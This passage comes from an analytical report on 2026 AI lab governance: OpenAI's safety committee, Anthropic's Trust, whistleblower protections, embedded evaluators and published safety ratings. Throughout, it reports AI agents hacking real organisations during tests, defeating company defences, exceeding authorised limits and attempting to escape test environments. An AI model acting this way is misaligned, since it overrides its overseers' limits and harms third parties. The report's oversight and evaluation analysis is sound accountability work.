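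In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI has given up on the model or might still release a corrected version. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says the model was cancelled, while OpenAI wrote in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

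OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, is the one most likely to become strong evidence if the company publishes more. Somebody had presumably wanted to release it. Paul Christiano, a critic of the industry, had joined the SSC less than three weeks before the news came out. The two events may be connected, but the timing alone doesn't show it.

But no public record shows that the committee rejected the model or that managers argued for it after seeing the tests. Managers could easily have made the same decision themselves. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have been disastrous for a company already under investigation. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general had begun looking into the Hugging Face attack by early September. The loss was also limited because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6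 Astra, released only weeks earlier.

If a future report showed that the chief executive had approved GPT-6.1 Astra and the SSC had then stopped it, the SSC's decision would meet all three conditions. If the report showed instead that managers had withdrawn the model before the SSC saw it, the governance structure would deserve little direct credit, though managers might have acted because they expected the SSC to block it.

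### Anthropic's incidents and its pause

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident happened in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

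These models had internet access by mistake and did not escape from a closed environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Not For Private Gain traces the error to an outside vendor's settings. It considers OpenAI's incident more serious because OpenAI's agents defeated the company's defences, worked together in large numbers and also misbehaved during training, which could have reinforced the behaviour.

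OpenAI's staff had also received warnings and carried on, while nothing similar has become public about Anthropic's staff. This counts only partly in Anthropic's favour, because if the company had no warning, its models attacked real organisations without anyone at the company noticing. More than three months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure, and OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. An outside vendor's mistake does not excuse Anthropic, which chose the vendor and could have checked the settings before testing models that can hack.

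Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it gave up time and slowed some research. Public accounts describe the pause as the company's decision and mention no role for the Trust, the directors it elects or the board's safety and risk committee. After four break-ins, managers had good reason to want a pause themselves. The decision therefore suggests that Anthropic took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the company's governance caused the pause.

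Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of test runs. This is not enough to show that Anthropic released a model with the kind of fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The rate depends on how hard the testers tried to provoke the behaviour and on what they counted as an attempt, and OpenAI has not published a comparable figure.

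### Companies without such structures

Meta and Google are a useful comparison because neither has a trust or foundation that protects a safety mission. In August 2026 Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes the incident to a vendor's misconfiguration, as in Anthropic's case. Axios wrote that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents, which would include Google, but there is too little detail to compare Google more closely.

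Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also postponed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through special shares, so he can accept a delay that other stockholders dislike. His control protects his own judgement rather than a safety mission, but in this case the result looked much like the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

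Meta has no special governance structure, yet it also delayed a model and had a break-in. Supporters of such structures therefore cannot treat a delay as proof that they work, and critics cannot treat the Hugging Face attack as proof that nonprofit control makes a company careless.

Even a perfect pattern among four companies would have been weak evidence. If exactly two of them had delayed a model, there would be a one in six chance of those two being OpenAI and Anthropic by luck alone, since there are six ways to choose two companies from four. The companies also differ in size, culture and the number of risky tests they run, any of which could explain a difference in their records.

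Outsiders also cannot judge a company's safety simply by counting incidents. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them, and one that reports them all will seem less safe than one that keeps quiet. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them presumably minor. Those totals may reflect how closely the companies watch their models as much as how dangerous the models are.

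The record is enough to reject the claims that OpenAI's SSC has never used its power and that a special structure prevents serious security failures. It cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have released more models, or released them sooner, under ordinary boards. To determine that, outsiders would need to see what managers proposed before the overseers responded, including proposals that managers withdrew.

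## What information reaches the overseers and the public

Overseers can stop a release only if they learn in time that something is wrong. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several OpenAI employees had seen warning signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not connect these signs. A reader can check for the same weakness at any company by tracing a hypothetical warning from the first person who notices a problem to the body that can act on it. The questions at each step are who has to pass the warning on, how quickly, and what they risk by doing so. The final question is what an outsider could confirm afterwards.

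The more people a warning has to pass through, the less likely it is to reach the overseers. If it has to pass through four people and each passes it on 80% of the time, the overseers hear about 41% of problems. If an outside assessor who reports directly to the overseers independently catches 30% of problems, the share they hear about rises to 59%. The gain would be smaller if the same managers decided what both the staff and the assessor could see.

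### Staff

Employees usually see a problem first, and they may be the only people who know what managers were told about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise.

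Anthropic had used milder terms than OpenAI. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had stopped the practice, and that it would not enforce the promise against anyone who raised a safety concern. A severance agreement normally offers a departing employee something extra, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away what its departing employees already owned.

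Secret terms also mislead outsiders. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were satisfied or afraid of losing their equity. The terms may have affected regulators too. Longterm Wiki, summarising a 2024 letter from Congress, reports that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally stopped them from making protected disclosures.

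OpenAI now publishes its whistleblowing rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith and requires managers to escalate serious issues promptly. Employees can go to their manager, to departments such as legal and compliance, or to an anonymous line that opened in April 2024. The policy also confirms their right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general.

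Anthropic has published a policy covering reports that it is violating its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, considered OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier developer, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed an earlier version of OpenAI's policy with the company's leaders.

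These policies show what the companies promise, but not whether employees trust them. Better evidence would be the number of safety reports each year, how many reached the board and how long that took.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate it. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing is too slow for a release decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning, so a report could reach the directors two months after the model went on sale.

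### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the newspaper's reporters later identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. The company did not identify the organisation or the information.

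Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political group opposed to concentrated control of AI, accused the company of punishing insiders for their warnings. thezvi adds that all three researchers had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. If they revealed a danger that managers were hiding, their dismissal would be alarming even if they broke a rule. Most companies would have dismissed them if they passed on trade secrets unrelated to safety. The information may also have been both commercially sensitive and important for judging a risk, in which case OpenAI and its critics could both be partly right.

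Employees who report a problem to a private research group may have little legal protection. SB 53 covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to such groups. OpenAI's published account of its reporting channels does not mention them either. An employee therefore takes a serious risk by consulting outside specialists without permission, even if the employee thinks only they would understand the problem.

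The dismissals may also make other employees more careful about what they tell approved assessors, as thezvi points out. OpenAI could reduce this effect by asking an outside lawyer to examine the case on behalf of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and publish one finding on whether the researchers had been trying to report a danger.

### The SSC and the Trust

Overseers also need a way to check what managers tell them. The 2025 restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the resources and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but had no chief executive and no known staff to oversee the business.

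The SSC might use consultants or borrow OpenAI Group's staff without announcing it, but borrowed staff would be checking their own managers' work. The committee gained an experienced AI researcher when Paul Christiano joined, but he is also a part-time director and cannot read the records of thousands of tests.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work this involves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A committee with no analysts of its own would find it even harder to check a disputed report before a release.

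Less is known about what information Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives. In 2023 Anthropic said that the trustees were entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A 2024 rule required managers to notify the Trust before a release, but the notice might have come too late for the trustees to replace a director who supported the release.

The Trust can also learn from the directors it elects, since Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect company records. But their duty of confidentiality may limit what they can tell the trustees. It is unclear whether the trustees can interview staff without managers present or hire technical advisers at Anthropic's expense. Without such rights, they would depend heavily on the company's own account of a risk.

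### OpenAI's outside assessors

Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap, because they work inside the company but answer to another organisation. Outside testers used to see a model mainly shortly before release. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that tests this late could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems began much earlier in development.

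Assessors also had limited rights to publish their findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the safety experiments for OpenAI's open model under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations and could publish its account of the review only with OpenAI's approval (METR, 2025).

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a pilot with four organisations:

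| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, is not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a longer study planned for 2027 |
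| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's outside assessors will see far more than ordinary outside testers do. Apollo can examine training data, source code and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Transluce can read the unedited written reasoning of several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use.

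Their contact with employees is more limited. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet.

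Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that managers had cut a test short, for example, Apollo could report this if it found a log that proved it. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say only that the refusal had limited its conclusions.

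OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions. It has agreed not to demand a cut from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can explain how the cuts affected their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers would then at least know that something important was missing.

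Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most serious limit on publication, which is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so this rule could keep a similar danger out of the public report.

However, Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take concerns directly to the committee. This may be the pilot's most useful contribution to OpenAI's governance, because it gives the SSC technical evidence that managers have not edited. Transluce is accepting no money from OpenAI, only computing, equipment and workspace, although OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.

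The pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and an employee would not normally leave after six weeks or need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first study is narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left OpenAI, outside assessors were negotiating over small improvements to their access even though Altman had already promised much more.

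### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

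METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted information. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

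The first major result came on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

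Concern about publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research is reasonable, since it might help a less careful rival. But Anthropic had described its redactions as narrow, whereas METR reported that the company could remove any non-public information from this assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, especially as METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

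Assessors' access and the publication of their findings therefore need separate checks. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR a much better chance of finding a problem than OpenAI's short pilots give their assessors, but outsiders may be no better able to verify the finding. It also matters for Anthropic's governance whether the Trust sees METR's unredacted work. If only managers see it, METR may improve their decisions without giving the trustees an independent source of information.

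Both companies also choose their evaluators, so either could end an arrangement after a critical report or invite a friendlier evaluator next time. Appointing evaluators for a long fixed term, and publishing the reasons if a term ends early, would make this harder.

### What the companies publish

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation's website listed no report on 1 October, before it was due, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Zico Kolter's court testimony therefore remains the most informative account of what the SSC has done.

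Not For Private Gain has proposed eight topics for the report. Several would show whether information reaches the SSC in time, including when staff told the committee about safety incidents and how it responded. The group requests figures on the committee's money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, because readers can compare figures from year to year. It also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

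METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, and SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. This is more outside checking than an ordinary company report receives. But even a Risk Report that describes a model accurately can leave readers unsure whether a director or trustee challenged the model's release.

As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Stockholders can sue over materially misleading statements, which gives managers a strong reason to check what they write. However, the test for disclosure is whether information matters to investors, so a company worth about $2 trillion might not have to disclose a dangerous near miss that cost it nothing.

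A stock market listing also gives Anthropic's employees federal protection if they report suspected securities fraud. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to tell their stockholders at least every two years how they have promoted their public benefit, but it does not require an independent check of the statement.

### What the law and the White House Accord require

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can keep these incident reports confidential, so they inform officials more than the public.

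New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law that also requires audits. How much the audits help will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and how much of the result becomes public.

In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November pilot supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and thezvi thinks this is plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the Accord while giving auditors or evaluators much less than employee-level access.

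Lawsuits can bring out information that companies would not volunteer. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and a settlement could leave most of the evidence secret. But the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and *Musk v. Altman* produced Kolter's account of the SSC's two delays. Such evidence usually arrives years after the decisions it concerns.

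### A public register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes two documents that a company could publish now, without waiting for a new law. The first, a governance map, would name who can stop each important action, who can overrule that person, and who must be told of the overruling. Important actions include starting a very large training run, releasing a powerful model, and letting agents work outside a closed environment.

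OpenAI could name its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as responsible for release decisions. It is less clear whom it would name as responsible for a decision to restart a test after a security alert, the decision that mattered before the Hugging Face attack.

The second document is a decision register, which staff would fill in before acting and update afterwards. Each entry records the evidence, any challenge, the decision, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full entry and the public would see a summary. The names of people who objected would stay private, so a junior employee could say no without harming her career.

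The table sets an invented entry beside what OpenAI has published about the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Part | Invented entry | Public record for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Model completed 9 of 100 test attacks; report dated 2 March | Detailed test results |
| Challenge | On 4 March a reviewer asked for two more months of work | Unknown |
| Decision | On 9 March Ruth Okell, chief executive, approved access for 40 organisations instead of a general release | Release on 3 September, initially to selected organisations; no person named |
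| Stop or reversal | Safety committee could halt the release until 12 March; staff had tested a one-hour shutdown on 5 March | SSC had the power to halt it; no account of whether it considered doing so |
| Outcome | After 90 days, two accounts suspended for misuse; general release still on hold | No matching account of the outcome |

The invented entry would pass the paper's four tests because it has a named decision-maker, a date, a number that somebody could check and a stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never tested its stop can pass by admitting it. The entry also shows that an objection led the chief executive to limit the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed by objections more informative than the number of outright stops.

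Until an independent supervisor existed, the company would keep the register itself and could leave out embarrassing decisions or understate objections. A named executive might also choose the option that was easiest to defend, even when another was safer. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

The cost of trying it would be small. OpenAI could start with entries for the two delays that Kolter described in court.

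## How to use published safety ratings

Few readers have time to trace the powers, duties and decisions of nine companies, and published safety ratings save them part of that work. Raters ask every company the same questions, collect scattered documents and repeat the assessment, so readers can see whether a company has changed.

Before relying on a grade, a reader should find out who the raters are, what they scored, which documents they used, and how much weight they gave each item. "Governance" needs particular care because one rater may use the word for a company's legal structure and another for its whistleblowing policy or the wording of its safety framework.

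### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, especially AI. FLI released the summer 2026 edition in July and still listed it on its website in early December.

The index covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six domains. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), in the domains they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

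| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are the smaller developers in the list. All three have ordinary for-profit structures and failed the governance domain.

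OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions of the index. It missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage still lists its grade as C+, so the change means very little.

One of the governance domain's four indicators covers company structure. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. If the four indicators counted equally, structure would make up about 4% of the overall score. A company whose structure grade fell from an A to an F would then lose about 0.17 points overall, which is less than the gap between the overall scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

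The experts also had little information. Anthropic's entry on structure repeats the text from summer 2025 and describes the Trust's board majority as still to come. OpenAI's entry describes the Foundation's control and the SSC but omits the mission-only rule and the two release delays that Zico Kolter had described in court three weeks before the evidence closed.

The experts' written comments are often more useful than their grades. For example, the experts recommend that OpenAI's leaders lose the ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and note that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

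### Recomputing a score

Outsiders cannot recompute the governance grade itself, because FLI keeps each expert's grades confidential. They can recompute one of its ingredients, the score for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. FLI's staff scored 29 items from 0 to 10 and sorted them into five groups. OpenAI's scores were:

| Group | Items | OpenAI's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
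| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 67 | 8.4 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 7 | 52 | 7.4 |
| Investigation | 5 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Oversight of the system | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 4 | 22 | 5.5 |

The average of the five group averages is 5.4, which matches FLI's published score.

The same calculation reproduces the published scores for Anthropic and Meta, but not for Google. FLI gives Google 9 for AI safety provisions, although all four items in that group show a 10. If the items are right, Google's total rises from 5.6 to 5.8 and it overtakes Anthropic. (The totals for xAI and Mistral do not match their items either, but both companies score very low in any case.)

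FLI also chose to weight each group of items equally, so each of the four items on AI safety counts twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels. The next table shows the results of applying other weights to the item scores as printed.

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's published scores | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Groups equal, recomputed | 5.65 | 5.38 | 5.85 | 4.74 |
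| All 29 items equal | 5.86 | 5.83 | 5.90 | 4.93 |
| Investigation counts double | 5.21 | 5.42 | 5.71 | 4.21 |
| AI safety provisions count double | 6.38 | 5.40 | 6.54 | 5.20 |

Anthropic is first in FLI's published scores, but third if investigation counts double. Doubling it is reasonable for someone who thinks, after the Hugging Face attack, that companies fail more often at acting on warnings than at receiving them. If all items count equally, Google has 171 points, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169. The order of these three companies is therefore almost no evidence of which has the best policy. Meta is fourth under all of these weightings, and also when the AI safety provisions count double, though only narrowly in that case.

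A small difference in a policy's wording can also change the ranking. OpenAI gets 10 for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, and Anthropic gets 0. If Anthropic added that promise, its total would rise by 0.4, which is more than the published gap between any two of the top three.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, has published a narrower and more detailed rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see exactly where they disagree.

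Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a smaller developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that staff follow the rules. The median company scored 20% but would score 75% if it copied the best practices. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

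Stelling and colleagues also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which often appear in passages about pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Vague promises are also hard to violate, which matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

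This method scores what a company has written in its framework, so it can miss governance powers set out in other documents. OpenAI's framework does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release, which appears in the restructuring agreements, so OpenAI presumably got no credit for it. The researchers also warn that they checked whether commitments exist, not how well companies carry them out.

### Two reviews of OpenAI's promises

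Two other reviews look only at OpenAI and ask whether it has kept the promises it made to the attorneys general. Campaigners wrote both.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a table of 20 commitments. Its five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, advocacy groups that consider OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public.

| Verdict | Number | Example |
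|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds its Class N stock |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders regularly meet the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation enough resources |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on its mission |

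The authors could confirm only a quarter of OpenAI's 20 commitments, and they had doubts about another quarter. Adding the first two rows gives a better result, 13 out of 20, but that total includes commitments rated "presumed compliant", which means only that the authors saw no sign of a breach. For instance, nothing about the meetings with the attorneys general is public.

Their doubt about resources is fairly convincing. The agreement that governs OpenAI Group's support for the Foundation is secret, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can halt a release. Their doubt about the mission-only rule is less convincing because it relies on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which do not show what directors were thinking.

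Parts of the table soon went out of date. It listed GPT-6 Astra as due for release "soon", and OpenAI released it on 3 September. It also listed no second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board on 9 September, although it is debatable whether a new director satisfies the exact wording. The deadline for the annual report passed in late October.

The second review, *OpenAI Report Card*, appeared in October. Its authors had complained to California's attorney general in May about the overlap between the two boards. They accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but conclude that OpenAI has satisfied the minimum terms of nonprofit control without fulfilling their intent. Their tone calls for some caution, because they say OpenAI acted "at the last minute" when by their own account it was about six weeks early.

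The most useful addition in *OpenAI Report Card* is its information about financial interests. Altman reportedly took no equity in the restructured company, but the report cites court filings and press reports that he has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Around two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own equity. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this self-dealing. The stakes create conflicts of interest, but they do not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI or that the three men pushed for it. The House Oversight Committee is investigating.

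### Do the raters agree?

FLI's experts and SaferAI's researchers both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were fully independent. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, so its experts were reading much of the same material, though they chose the grades themselves.

The other raters also overlap. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of FLI's seven experts, and Encode employs two of the people who wrote Not For Private Gain's table. *OpenAI Report Card* cites Not For Private Gain. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but agreement among these four ratings is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones.

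The ratings also disagree in places. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, whereas *Not For Private Gain* marks the promise to keep the mission unchanged as "compliant". The one-sentence mission lacks the word "safely", which appeared in the old tax filings, but Delaware's attorney general still reads it as including safe development, so the criticism in *OpenAI Report Card* seems overstated.

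Another disagreement is about whistleblowing policies. AIWI preferred OpenAI's, whereas FLI, which had AIWI's help with its research, scored Anthropic's slightly higher. Both views are defensible, because OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of misconduct while Anthropic's has more provisions specific to AI safety.

FLI's grades have changed in ways that are hard to explain. *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, from the Croatian technology site Bug, reports that Anthropic got an A- for governance in an earlier edition, apparently that of summer 2025. By summer 2026 the grade was a B, although the entry on Anthropic's structure had not changed and the company had since published a whistleblowing policy. The experts may have become stricter or given more weight to something else. Because FLI does not publish individual grades, readers cannot tell whether the seven experts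 roughly agreed on a B or some gave an A and others a C.

### Do unusual structures score higher?

The two companies with unusual structures have the two highest grades in governance. This result follows partly from the experts' grading criteria, which included structure.

A fairer test leaves that domain out and converts the letter grades for the other five into points. Anthropic then averages about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. Anthropic still leads clearly, but OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, is barely ahead of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company. Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta, though neither has a special body to protect a safety mission.

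The sample includes only two unusual structures, so the pattern cannot show that structure causes good practice. Anthropic's founders already cared about safety and might have written a detailed safety framework at any kind of company.

The index also shows that a company's description of its legal status can be out of date. xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but it continued to describe itself as one in court until at least May 2025. A rater who relied on its court filings would have credited it with a duty it no longer had.

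### Did the ratings anticipate the incidents of 2026?

FLI released its index days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack provides a rough test of the index, and the letter grades did badly on it. FLI had named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment because OpenAI tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers.

The comments were more useful. FLI noted that outside testing at OpenAI had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. This was close to the real problem but not the same, because the attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Stelling and colleagues had also warned in 2025 that companies' defences against loss of control were badly underdeveloped and that most companies had almost no process for finding unknown risks. Their warning applied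 to the whole industry, so nobody could have used it to predict which company would have an incident first.

Anthropic's case is more troubling for raters because its models' first break-in happened before FLI stopped collecting evidence, but the company disclosed it only afterwards. FLI's current harms domain includes an indicator for major safety incidents, and Anthropic got the highest grade in that domain, a B-, from experts who could not have known about the break-in.

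The leading companies run more hacking tests and report more of what goes wrong, so a link between high grades and reported incidents does not mean that high grades lead to more incidents. Similarly, DeepSeek's lack of a reported break-in does not show that its F was undeserved.

### Silence, self-reporting and old evidence

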